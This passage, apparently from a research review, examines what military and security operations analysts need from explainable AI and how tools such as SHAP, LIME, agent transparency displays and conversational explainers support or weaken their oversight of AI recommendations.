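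The requirements for explanation came from the way human analysts work together. An instructor at the Army's intelligence school at Fort Huachuca described how junior analysts do the research and senior analysts brief the results to the commander. The senior analyst has to answer the commander's questions and sometimes sends the junior analyst back to find out more. A planner who uses an AI is in the senior analyst's position. If the commander asks why the team should spend a week on one server, the planner needs to know the assumptions, sources, logic and limits of the AI's advice. The planner must also be able to correct the AI's inputs and ask it follow-up questions.

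The researchers applied the agent transparency model, a three-level scheme for what an AI agent should show, to the AI's work and listed what the planner would need to see and change at each level. For example, the AI might warn that an intruder will attack a mail server.

- The planner needs to see which data the AI used and why it treated another base's network as similar. If that network runs different software, the planner should be able to remove it.
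- The planner needs to know why the AI ranked one vulnerability above the rest, and must be able to tell it that the network's owners fixed the fault last week.
- For the prediction itself, the planner needs the attack pattern that the AI matched, and a way to ask what would happen if the intruder tried something else.
- The AI should also show where it is least certain, for example because records are missing or the intruder may be hiding its activity.

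Ten experts then reviewed mock-up screens in three sessions. They consistently asked to be able to edit the information. They said that network maps were often out of date and that some harmless incidents recurred every time a system started up. The ability to edit matters for oversight because a planner who learns from an explanation that the AI relied on an old map still needs a way to replace the map and rerun the analysis.

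The time available varied, as it does in targeting. Teams supporting commands in active combat regions often got urgent tasks with little detail, while others learned of a mission a year or more in advance.

The reviewers liked the concept, but they were looking at drawings of an interface, and nobody asked them to judge whether a particular recommendation was wrong. The study is good evidence about the planner's job but much weaker evidence that the proposed explanations would help.

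### What analysts want at each tier

The largest set of statements from operators comes from civilian and government security operations centres. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) collected 248 survey responses and interviewed 24 analysts on four continents. All had at least a year's experience. The researchers recruited partly by asking participants to pass the invitation on, so well-connected analysts may be overrepresented.

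Many centres divide their analysts into three tiers, and the interviewees wanted different things at each.

- Tier 1 analysts, who do triage, wanted a short summary, the matching sign of an attack (such as a known malicious domain) and a recommended next step. Nine of the interviewees were in this tier.
- The 11 Tier 2 analysts, who investigate incidents, wanted a timeline or narrative that linked related alerts.
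- The four Tier 3 analysts, who hunt for hidden threats and refine detection rules, wanted the model's internals, its uncertainty and its behaviour over time.

Analysts also wanted explanations to draw on knowledge of their own organisation. One manager said a confidence percentage would mean more with some context about how the system had generated it. The need for organisational knowledge also appeared in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), for which researchers spent about 14 months inside a university's centre. Triage there required analysts to combine formal procedures with local knowledge of systems, users and recurring alerts.

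Few interviewees mentioned using feature scores or uncertainty figures during live work, which is understandable when analysts are busy. But an uncertainty figure is one of the few parts of an explanation that can cast doubt on the AI's conclusion, so if designers remove it because nobody asks for it, analysts lose a reason to stop and check.

Hepenstal and McNeish (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argued that defence and security users need explanations tailored to their role and to the system component being explained. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* identifies three persistent barriers to delivering explanations: weak integration with analysts' tools, formats that do not match security concepts, and delays during live investigations.

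### CORTEX and its risks

Rastogi and colleagues propose a framework called CORTEX, not to be confused with the triage agents of the same name. It would adjust each explanation to the analyst's tier, the urgency of the alert and the stage of the investigation. One component keeps a profile of the analyst, a second gathers threat intelligence and the organisation's history, and a third writes the explanation in layers. A fourth records which panels the analyst opens or skips and changes the default display to match.

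In one example, a Tier 1 analyst sees that a computer has contacted a known malicious address, along with advice to isolate the computer and escalate the case. If the analyst escalates it, colleagues at higher tiers see earlier failed logins and matching attack patterns, and can choose to see feature attributions.

This would save time, but it gives the least evidence to the person who sees the alert first. If the "known malicious" address now belongs to a harmless company, the Tier 1 analyst has little on the screen that would reveal the mistake. Rastogi and colleagues recognise that junior analysts may blindly trust an authoritative explanation they do not fully understand. The component that learns from skipped panels could make this worse by gradually showing less source data to analysts who never open it under pressure.

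One of the paper's sample explanations contains mistakes of this sort. It turns three log entries into a short narrative: a failed password, an account gaining administrator rights, and an outbound connection. The narrative describes a successful brute-force attack, but the log contains one failed login and no successful one. It also assigns the events to a technique that uses the Windows command shell, although the log comes from a Unix-like system. An analyst could catch both errors by checking the log, but would be unlikely to catch them from the narrative alone.

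Rastogi and colleagues also report a pilot in which analysts sorted ten alerts. Average triage time was 4.1 minutes with a basic interface and 3.3 minutes with CORTEX, and reported mental workload was 18 per cent lower with CORTEX. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82 per cent of the time with CORTEX and 64 per cent without it. They do not say how many people took part or how many of the ten alerts the AI got wrong. The trust measure is also flawed, because an analyst who trusts a confident but mistaken model scores well on it.

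Their "Trust–Explainability curve" is also uncertain. It shows trust rising with the detail of an explanation up to a point and then falling. The published scores for ten analysts show no fall, averaging 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The researchers left out some data for lack of space. Several of the highest scores accompany praise for recommended actions, so the scores may reflect useful content more than the amount of detail. The interviews do support the simpler claim that analysts skip long explanations during triage.

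### Accepting a less accurate AI

Rastogi and colleagues found that participants were consistently willing to accept AI outputs, even less accurate ones, if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is a concern if explanations are meant to support oversight.

A wrong alert can come with a relevant explanation, as with the 3 a.m. login. If analysts accept a less accurate AI because its explanations are relevant, they will face more errors and be less likely to catch them.

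The published support for the finding is thin. The clearest remark comes from one analyst, who thought that extra information with "60%" accuracy would still save time almost 60 per cent of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it failed. This reasoning leaves out the harm from wrong information the other 40 per cent of the time. It also assumes that analysts find out about their mistakes, but an analyst who dismisses a real attack as harmless may never learn of the error.

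Eriksson and Grov make a more defensible case for accepting lower accuracy in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, a Norwegian study from 2022. They suggest that a model with more false alerts may be preferable if people can understand and analyse its alerts more easily. This could be true if analysts caught enough of the additional errors. Suppose a model makes five errors in 100 alerts and analysts catch one, so four get through. A more explainable model that makes ten errors would do better only if analysts caught at least seven. Neither study measured how many errors analysts caught.

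### The Norwegian interviews on SHAP and LIME

Eriksson and Grov, the latter from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one security operations centre. The interviewees saw alerts about a port scan, in which an intruder probes a computer for services to attack. One alert came from a conventional rule that fires when one address sends more than 50 packets of a certain type in a second. Another came from a neural network that gave a score between 0 and 1, with scores above 0.5 treated as malicious.

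The analysts interviewed saw the neural network's alert without an explanation, with one from LIME and with one from SHAP. Both methods vary the input and record how the score changes. LIME fits a simple model to variations close to the original case, while SHAP averages each feature's contribution over many combinations of features. For each method, the analysts received a table of the three most influential features and a written account of why those features might matter.

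Some participants found this useful. One said that the methods would speed up the work by pointing to values "I never would have thought of checking". But overall, the participants saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert. They thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge, and they did not consider the explanations sufficient for an actual decision.

The features suggest one reason. The second most influential was a "time to live" value of 254, which limits how many network devices a packet can pass through. The sending computer sets the starting value, so a model could learn to associate 254 with attacks only because the attacking machines in its training data used that setting. SHAP can show an analyst that the value influenced the model, but the analyst needs to know about the training data to judge whether the model should have relied on it.

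Many interviewees did want to know more about the model. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had expected to hide such details from analysts. It also seems to conflict with Rastogi's interviews, where most analysts cared more about next steps than about how the model worked. The settings may explain some of the difference. The Norwegians, most of whom had a master's degree, were discussing a few alerts at length, while many of Rastogi's interviewees were describing what they would read during a rush. People may want to understand a model before they rely on it but have no time for its internals when an alert arrives. Training could cover how the model works, so that the alert screen can focus on next steps.

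Before they saw the examples, the interviewees said that, in general, they wanted alerts they could act on, with a clear account of what had triggered the alert and where the sensor sat in the network. They also wanted to see earlier analyses of the same type of alert and how accurate the rule or model had been in the past. The request for past accuracy fits Wood's view that operators mainly need to know when a system works and when it fails.

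### British work on trust in autonomous cyber defence

Autonomous defence software may act before anyone reads its explanation, which changes what the explanation is for. Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, run by the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, develops agents that respond to attacks on military networks. In *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, Revell (2023) writes that an explanation should convey the state of the system, the limits beyond which confidence falls, how the agent interpreted expected and unexpected results, and the reasons for its decisions.

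One research team concluded that step-by-step explanations and post-mortems need different designs. During an incident, a defender may want to know why the agent has just disconnected a server and how to reverse it. Afterwards, an investigator can replay the whole episode. User evaluations also showed that technical explanations needed to come with visual displays of context and remedial actions. The distinction between live explanations and post-mortems will matter more if the programme reaches its goal of "Full Auto" defence. Frazer-Nash's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025) reports that, by the programme's final year, several of its concepts were ready for further development to support human defenders.

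Revell reports that evaluators have to separate the quality of the agent from the quality of the explanation, a problem that also affects the interviews. Users who praise a display may simply be pleased that the agent stopped the attack. Another project in the programme had a clear interface that let users question individual results, but its model for identifying malicious insiders performed poorly, partly because malicious and innocent insiders behaved alike. A clear explanation of such a model's output could make a false accusation more convincing.

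Explanations can also help an enemy. Another project studied attackers who use a model's explanations to reconstruct its training data. The project's best combination of defences increased the attackers' reconstruction error by an average of about 33 per cent. On a military network, a display that shows defenders which signals matter must therefore not give an intruder the same information, a requirement that none of the interviewed analysts raised.

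Revell presents greater user satisfaction, confidence and acceptance as benefits of explaining autonomous decisions. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) express a similar hope in the title of *Trust equals less death*, whose framework covers automated defence systems more generally. But trust prevents deaths only when the system is right. An evaluation that measured only acceptance would count a defender's approval of a wrong action as a good result.

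### Maathuis's frameworks for military cyber operations

Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands has done the most to apply these ideas to offensive cyber operations. In her 2022 paper on targeting, the source of the broad definition of military cyber XAI given earlier, she distinguishes those who build, regulate or manage a system from the audience that uses its results. She then links explanations to phases of the targeting cycle.

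- In target development and capability analysis, staff need to know where a target is, both physically and digitally, which of its vulnerabilities they could exploit, and what intelligence they would lose by attacking it.
- When the system matches a target with a cyber weapon during capability analysis, it should give reasons that staff can pass on to the people who plan and carry out the attack.
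- During the commander's decision and the execution of the mission, decision-makers need the result of the proportionality assessment and the rules that produced it.

In the proportionality example, if the AI finds that an attack would be disproportionate, its explanation of the target's location, vulnerabilities and connections may still be useful for intelligence or a later operation.

Maathuis, in *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations* (2024), defines human-centred AI as a field that bases the design and use of AI systems on human needs, reasoning, input, control and feedback. The paper applies each element to proportionality. The need is the military objective, and the reasoning is a comparison of the expected collateral damage with the expected advantage. The inputs include the target's location and the weapon's characteristics, and the assessment also covers nearby civilian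 objects and the rules of engagement. Designers decide in advance how much autonomy the weapon has and how people can control it.

This is a sensible checklist of what a commander should be able to see, but it is less useful for detecting a mistake in one of the items. If the list of civilian objects omits a clinic that depends on the target server, the explanation could be complete by the framework's standards even though the verdict is wrong. The 2022 paper's criteria for a good explanation have a similar gap. They include fidelity to the system's actions, clarity and usefulness, but not the share of wrong recommendations that users reject.

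Maathuis proposed a framework for human-centred explainable AI in 2023. Maathuis also addresses responsibility and trustworthiness in *On the Road to Designing Responsible AI Systems in Military Cyber Operations* (2022) and *Towards Trustworthy AI-Based Military Cyber Operations* (2024), the second of which treats explainable AI as one means of achieving transparency. *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) covers a military's control over its data and models, which an operator needs before anyone can supply a full explanation.

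The frameworks come from a literature review and are illustrated with scenarios. Maathuis has not tested them on operators, so they remain proposals about what people should need. Their agreement with the interviews on some points does not independently confirm them, since both draw on the same research on explainable AI.

### Why stated preferences are weak evidence

Operators' statements about their work deserve considerable weight. A planner who says that network maps are out of date is reporting a problem they have seen many times. But an operator who says that a certain explanation would improve their decisions is predicting their own behaviour.

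Predictions about what users will need from an AI often rest on little experience. The military experts surveyed for *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) wanted an AI teammate to warn them when it was likely to fail. They had little or no experience with autonomous agents, and what they had came mostly from things like car navigation and computer game characters. Their request is reasonable, but they could not know whether they would still heed the warnings after seeing many of them.

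An interviewee also cannot report an error that went unnoticed. Suppose an analyst relies on a tool's rationales for a month and accepts eight wrong alerts because of them. If nobody discovers the errors, the analyst will remember a tool that was quick and always made sense, and will recommend it to colleagues. People can also be sincerely wrong about what influenced a choice, as in the psychology experiments that Kovite describes.

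Preferences can still help designers, because an explanation that nobody reads cannot improve oversight. *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from the British and American defence research programme DAIS, reports that users preferred examples as explanations for images and sound, but LIME for text. A designer could reasonably start with those formats, but choosing between them for a targeting system would require an experiment that includes wrong recommendations.

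### Requirements by role

The evidence is most direct for analysts and planners. The requirements for commanders and legal advisers come from law, scholarship and Maathuis's frameworks, so the views of the people who approve attacks are the least well documented here. For example, the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports a workshop of scholars, some with operational experience, rather than a survey of the advisers who review targets.

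| Role | What the explanation should provide | Does it rest on operators' own statements? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage analyst | What triggered the alert, local context, similar past alerts, a next step | Yes: interviews and a survey, mostly civilian |
| Planner | Assumptions, sources, logic and limits; the means to correct inputs and ask questions | Yes: interviews and reviews with cyber protection teams and other experts |
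| Commander | Expected harm and advantage, the evidence for each and its age | No: law and literature review; planners describe commanders' questions second-hand |
| Legal adviser | Evidence that the target is military, likely effects on civilians, the rules applied | No: legal texts and scholars |
| Engineer | Model internals, feature scores, known failures, model version | Partly: developers' reports and senior analysts' requests |

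## How explanation interfaces for operators are built

Designers of an explanation interface must choose what to compute about an AI's output and how to display the result. The computation is easiest to follow in a small invented example, a login alert.

### One alert and five explanations

A model gives every login a score between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alert when the score exceeds 0.5. The model uses two features: whether repeated failed logins came before the successful one, and whether the connection came from an unusual source address. Both are true of one administrator's login.

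| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Repeated failed logins only | 0.4 |
| Unusual source address only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Feature attribution has to divide the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 between the two features. They reinforce each other, which complicates the division: failed logins add 0.3 on their own but 0.6 when the address is also unusual. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members, deals with this by averaging a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to machine learning under the name SHAP. For feature *i* among *n* features, the contribution is

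φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. S contains s features, and v(S) is the score when the model uses only those features. With two features, the fraction is always one half.

- Failed logins: ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45
- Unusual address: ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.35

The contributions add up to 0.8, the rise in the score. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values have this property and two others: an absent feature contributes zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

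Real models are harder to explain this way. Twenty features have about a million possible subsets, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases, often assuming that the features are independent. "Without the unusual address" then means "with addresses drawn from the background data", and the contributions depend on which logins the developer chose as background. An analyst who sees "failed logins: 0.45" would not know about that choice.

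*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which instead fits a linear formula to variations of the input and gives the most weight to those close to the original. If LIME gives the full alert a weight of 4, each version with one feature removed a weight of 2, and the version with both removed a weight of 1, the best-fitting formula assigns 0.5 to the failed logins and 0.4 to the address. These add up to 0.9, although the two features together raised the score by only 0.8, and the formula predicts about 0.87 for the full alert instead of its actual score of 0.9.

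Different weights would give different contributions. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights come from rules of thumb, and they derive the weights that would make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. When there are many features, LIME also samples its variations at random, so two runs on the same alert can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook this sort of uncertainty. Computational tests are needed to determine whether either method's numbers are faithful to a particular model.

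The table also gives the counterfactual explanation. Without the failed logins the score would be 0.3, and without the unusual address it would be 0.4. Both scores are below the 0.5 threshold, so removing either feature cancels the alert. The attribution ranks the failed logins first, whereas the counterfactual shows that the alert needed both features. This is useful if the analyst discovers that the "unusual" address is a gateway that colleagues installed last week, because the model would not have raised an alert if the address had not counted as unusual.

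An operator can't tell from either result whether the login was hostile. A thief guessing a password and an engineer mistyping one on a borrowed laptop would both get a score of 0.9, with the same contributions and the same counterfactual. Further analysis of the model can't distinguish the two cases because its input is the same for both.

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure can also mislead, because it averages over different conditions. Suppose that 90 of the last 100 alerts with this score were attacks, but only three of the 12 that came during scheduled maintenance were. An analyst who sees "90 per cent" on a maintenance night would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack, since only 25 per cent of the maintenance alerts were attacks.

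Source data can settle the question. The login records would show whether there were 200 failures in a minute, which suggests password-guessing software, or three failures in two minutes, which suggests a person typing. The maintenance schedule would show whether an engineer had permission to work on the server, and a phone call could confirm that the engineer was there.

A rationale that describes the login as consistent with a stolen password would add no evidence beyond the two features. It would be more useful if the language model that wrote it could search the maintenance schedule and quote the relevant entry, or report that there was none.

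### Choices on the screen

Designers must decide which of these things the analyst sees by default. In the position paper *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues from several NATO countries complain that AI detection tools usually report a suspicious indicator without its context. Putting that context behind a button would not help much if busy analysts never press it.

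Designers can choose what to show first by reviewing closed cases. If maintenance caused 60 of the last 100 false login alerts, the interface should show the maintenance schedule beside the alert and keep the SHAP scores behind the button. Few research teams begin by studying users' work in this way. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) surveyed 53 publications that involved users. About 85 per cent had people evaluate a finished design, but only 28 per cent studied users and their work beforehand. Fewer than half of the interfaces were interactive, so most did not let users ask for a different explanation.

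The right amount of detail also depends on the reader. Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, describe an explanation made of layers, which each recipient can read to a different depth. The first layer, traceability, links the output to the model's internal states. The justification layer connects the input to the conclusion in terms a person can understand, and the assurance layer relates the conclusion to policy and to the alternatives the system considered.

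In their example, software watching a market's security cameras flags movement as violent. The system retrieves sound recordings, which contain rhythmic chanting, and passes everything to a person with local experience, who recognises a harmless dance. The traceability layer would highlight the movements that triggered the warning, which would explain the false alarm but not correct it. The correction comes from the sound recordings and the person's knowledge of the custom. The researchers therefore also want "tellability", meaning that people can give the system facts it lacks.

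Lavigne and colleagues are sceptical about explanations for end users, calling them "often only a necessary crutch" for people who would rather have a tool they can rely on. They make an exception for high-stakes decisions, where they say designers should build explanation in from the start instead of adding it to an unreliable model. They also propose that security operations centres monitor their AI components, for instance by checking whether the input data has changed since training. For the login alert, a notice that half the staff had moved to new addresses since the model was trained could be more useful than any attribution.

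#### Showing uncertainty

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, reviews research on displaying uncertainty and reaches few firm conclusions. People misread extreme probabilities. For example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Some experiments found that frequencies such as "9 in 10" helped people reason, but others found no improvement. Chen and colleagues favour ranges and graphics over bare numbers, with special training in how to read these displays.

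A graphic can also mark which inputs are doubtful. In one study described by Chen and colleagues, a planning aid coloured each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability. When the workload was high, performance dropped less among people who had the colours than among those who did not. On the login alert, a yellow mark could indicate that the list of known addresses was three weeks old, so the analyst would know to check it. But designers can put too much into one graphic. Another team combined five levels of evidence about trust in a single icon, and Chen and colleagues doubted that users could remember all the combinations.

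They also recommend describing military outcomes as chances of success instead of failure, since people reason poorly about losses. This advice is questionable for oversight, because a strike with a "95 per cent chance of success" still has a one-in-twenty chance of going wrong, and the officer who could stop it needs to know what going wrong would involve.

#### Judging first and recording disagreement

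Some interfaces hide the AI's verdict until operators have entered their own, so that they have to judge the case independently. Experiments with civilians have tested this. The method can only partly work in alert triage, because analysts know that an alert reached the queue for a reason. A centre could mix in logins that the AI had classified as harmless, but analysts would then have more cases to examine. The method suits targeting better, because an analyst could describe an object in an image before learning that the software had labelled it a rocket launcher.

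How an interface handles disagreement can also influence the decision. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, a tired operator has an incentive to accept. Requiring equal effort for both would remove this incentive but slow down routine cases.

Recording only whether the analyst accepted or rejected the AI's advice is also too coarse. Chen and colleagues list a case that a simple table of right and wrong advice leaves out, in which the operator correctly overrides the AI but then makes a different mistake. An analyst might rightly reject the AI's suggestion of a stolen password, close the case as maintenance, and miss a dishonest employee. To learn from such cases, a centre would have to keep a record of what was on the screen, what the analyst concluded and whatever investigators later found.

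### The agent transparency model

Explaining an agent that plans and acts requires more than explaining a single score. In the 2014 report, Chen and colleagues proposed the agent transparency model, which divides the explanation into three levels. The model draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next. The three levels could apply to a cyber agent that proposes disabling the administrator's account in response to the login alert.

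1. The first level covers the agent's current state, goal and proposed action. The screen would show that the agent is trying to contain an intrusion, has retrieved the login records, and wants to disable the account.
2. The second level covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. The agent treated the password as stolen. It ruled out disconnecting the whole server because the server also handles the unit's email.
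3. The third level covers the predicted outcome, its likelihood and the uncertainty. Disabling the account would probably lock out an intruder, but it would also interrupt any legitimate work. The agent has no access to tonight's maintenance schedule.

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs all three levels of transparency. When time is short, the first and third levels, the proposed action and its likely outcome, may be enough. Leaving out the second level, the agent's reasoning, saves reading but hides some errors. If the agent relied on an old list of addresses, for example, an analyst who didn't see its reasoning would probably miss the mistake. The note about the missing schedule would still give the analyst a reason to check.

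The report includes designs for people who supervise several unmanned vehicles. In one, a vehicle's icon is larger if the vehicle can reach the target sooner and fainter if its equipment is less suitable. When the agent sends a distant vehicle instead of a closer one, the operator can see why from the closer one's large but faint icon. Another design shows each plan's expected fuel use as a row of blocks with a red line at the refuelling limit. Both show constraints at a glance, but they rely on the agent's own data. If the database wrongly lists a vehicle's camera as broken, the icon will be faint even though the camera works.

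Chen and colleagues aim for appropriate reliance, so trust should fall if transparency reveals that a system is unreliable. They also warn that more information generally means more work for the operator. For that reason, a review by Australia's DST Group looked at response time and workload as well as performance. Researchers have since run trials of the model, some with soldiers.

### Prototypes for military users

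Several teams have turned such ideas into software or detailed designs. A prototype shows that a design is feasible, but showing that it helps operators requires an experiment in which some of the recommendations are wrong.

#### The simulated cyber analyst

*Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment* (Wang, Karpurapu and Holder, 2022) describes a prototype of the AI "junior analyst" that the US Army study of cyber protection teams led to. Real incident reports were too sensitive to use, so the researchers generated artificial ones from the attack groups and techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They represented each attack as a list of 191 ones and zeros, with an entry for each technique, and flipped 38 of the entries at random to imitate attackers who change their habits.

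They then trained five kinds of model to identify the group behind an attack. A decision tree was right in 88 per cent of cases, and a nearest-neighbour method, which looks for the most similar known group, was right in 93 per cent. The paper describes these two as the best performers, but two other methods scored 97 and 98 per cent in its results.

Wang and colleagues chose the nearest-neighbour method over the tree because of its explanations. An explanation from the tree followed the path of its decisions and listed 11 techniques in a row, which they considered accurate but too hard for anyone without deep knowledge of cyber operations. The nearest-neighbour method names the closest groups and uses the distance to each as a confidence score. The user can then see when two groups are almost equally close, a warning they would miss if the method named only one.

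However, a distance is not a probability, and an attacker who copies another group's techniques would appear very close to that group. Random changes to the data do not test for this kind of deception, which is common in cyberspace.

The software predicts the attacker's next move by taking the last two techniques seen on a machine and looking up which technique most often followed those two in the suspected group's simulated attacks. If the group has been misidentified, the prediction can also be wrong, and a planner who checks only the prediction may not notice that the error began with the identification.

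The user of the test version has to protect three simulated networks of 10 or 11 machines each, with too few working hours to repair every machine. Clicking on a machine brings up its vulnerabilities, their estimated impact, the probable attackers, their likely next steps and the hours needed for repairs. Once the user has assigned the hours, the program simulates attacks and shows which machines were compromised. This is a good basis for an experiment because hours spent on one machine can't be spent on another, and the user's choices have a visible result. The paper reports no trials with people, but the team planned to run them next.

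#### Australian explanations for commanders

The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* summarises work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The team drew on theories of how people make sense of complex situations to build a model that extracts an AI system's decision process and presents it to military commanders. In a series of experiments, people allocated resources with the help of an AI planning agent. Those who received explanations performed better and trusted the agent more than those who did not.

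This goes further than a demonstration because it compares people with and without explanations. But the university gives no figures and does not say how often the planning agent was wrong. If the agent was usually right, people could have improved just by following it more often. The work led to a three-year project on maritime scenarios, which is closer to the problem of oversight because intelligence analysts have to judge both a decision and the information behind it.

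#### Letting confidence decide what people check

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, hosted by West Point, is by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College. In a large war, they write, AI could quickly find thousands of possible targets, far more than analysts could inspect. They propose software that sets how much checking each target gets, based on the AI's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk.

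Risk tolerance and confidence both run from 0 to 100, and the commander sets the risk tolerance with a dial. The software uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.25. Each rule produces a score of 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. If two rules produce moderate, one minimum and one maximum, the average is 0.5. The software assigns minimum involvement below 0.25, maximum above 0.75 and moderate in between.

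With maximum human involvement, a person verifies the AI's output at every stage. With moderate involvement, a person steps in when the confidence or the risk assessment does not meet a strict threshold. With minimum involvement, the AI handles detection, the choice of weapon and the check for danger to civilians and friendly forces. An officer always makes the final decision to fire.

The design makes explicit a trade-off that armies might otherwise make by accident, and it directs people to the doubtful cases. Its weakness is that it depends on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. Lowrance and colleagues themselves point out that a classifier trained on exposed vehicles in summer is likely to make mistakes with partly hidden ones in winter. It may make those mistakes with high confidence. If 2 per cent of 800 high-confidence detections are wrong, 16 errors could reach the final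 officer without an earlier human check. If winter raises the error rate to 10 per cent and the confidence scores stay the same, 80 errors could.

The final officer is then the only safeguard and needs to know which stages nobody has checked, which a green "high confidence" label would not show.

The paper does not test the design. One of its suggestions for later work is to let the software learn, from how often people correct the AI, how much checking to require. This could go wrong if operators have automation bias, because the fewer errors they caught, the more reliable the AI would appear and the less checking the software would require.

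### Agents that work in many steps

Newer systems based on language models investigate alerts as well as scoring them, choosing what to look up next after each result. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes an agent that researchers built inside a university's security operations centre. The agent first queries threat-intelligence services to check whether an outside address is malicious. It then searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, finds out which device held that address at the time, and identifies the owner. Finally, it writes a report for the analyst.

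Each step depends on the one before. If every step is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all four will be right about 81 per cent of the time. One likely error is to look up the wrong hour and find a device that received the same address later. The rest of the investigation would be sound but would concern the wrong person, and a summary of the conclusion would not reveal the error.

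The researchers dealt with this by making the report easy to check. It presents the evidence in the format analysts use for their own reports. After analysts gave feedback, the team added an automated browser that visits the page behind each lookup and takes a screenshot. An analyst can compare the time in the screenshot with the time of the alert without repeating the search. The agent can only read data, so a failed investigation wastes time but doesn't change anything on the network.

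Analysts can also edit the instructions that set the order of the searches, the conditions for giving up on a lead and the layout of the report, so they can correct a recurring mistake without waiting for a developer. Two analysts may therefore get different evidence about the same alert, and a reviewer needs to know which version of the instructions each used. The system logs those versions.

*CORTEX* divides triage among several agents. One examines the sequence of behaviour, others collect evidence from outside systems, and another combines the findings into a decision that people can audit. This division could help an analyst locate an error, provided they can open the individual findings as well as the combined decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* found that research concentrates on automating tasks or assisting analysts,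 and that collaboration in which person and AI adapt to each other remains largely unrealised.

### Asking a language model for explanations

A conversational interface lets the operator type a question instead of searching through charts. Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) built one for alerts about attacks on drones in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. A language model matches each question to one of four tools, which provide a feature's general effect on the detection model, SHAP scores for the alert, a counterfactual, and the result of changing a value. The language model then runs the tool and puts the result into words.

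For the login alert, an analyst could ask what the score would have been with a familiar address. The tool would return 0.4, and the language model would write that there would have been no alert. This is easier than reading a chart, but the language model may introduce errors by misunderstanding the question or misstating the answer. None of the four tools can answer "Was this an attack?", although a fluent reply might give the impression that one had.

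The researchers compared the chat with a dashboard that offered the same four tools, and with no explanation. They divided 57 people with some experience of AI among the three conditions. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, first alone and then with the AI's help. The AI was wrong on six, and the researchers included mistakes made with high confidence so that participants could not rely on the confidence score alone.

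| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard, at 4.1 against 3.9. But when chat users were initially right and the AI was wrong, they nearly always gave up their correct answer. Overall accuracy rose with both kinds of explanation, but the AI was right on 14 of the 20 alerts, so someone who always agreed with it would have scored 70 per cent, almost the same as the chat users.

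The groups were small, and the participants were not drone operators. The published tests also compare all three conditions together, so the difference between chat and dashboard is less certain than the difference between explanations and no explanations. Still, the result is a serious warning for military designers. Both interfaces offered the same four tools, yet participants kept the fewest of their own correct answers when using the interface that people found more useful.

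The researchers suspect that a coherent story makes uncertainty less noticeable and gives people less reason to inspect the data. They suggest features that make users stop and verify the evidence. For the login alert, the chat could show the relevant log lines beside each claim, note that the maintenance schedule was not among its inputs, and prompt the analyst to check the schedule before closing the case.

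## Tests of whether explanations are true to the model

An explanation can make sense and still be false. SHAP and LIME only estimate what a detector did, and a language model generates a rationale much as it generates any other text. Suppose a display attributes the administrator's login alert mainly to the time, 3 a.m. Most analysts would find this plausible, but the invented model in the worked example used only the failed logins and the source address. Researchers can detect such an error without asking anyone's opinion, by running the model again on altered inputs and comparing its behaviour with the explanation.

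### Three tests and what they miss

The removal test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, usually by replacing them with a neutral value, and measures how much the output changes. For example, an explanation might attribute a score of 0.9 mainly to the hour, 3 a.m. If the tester changes the hour to noon and the score stays at 0.9, the explanation has failed the test.

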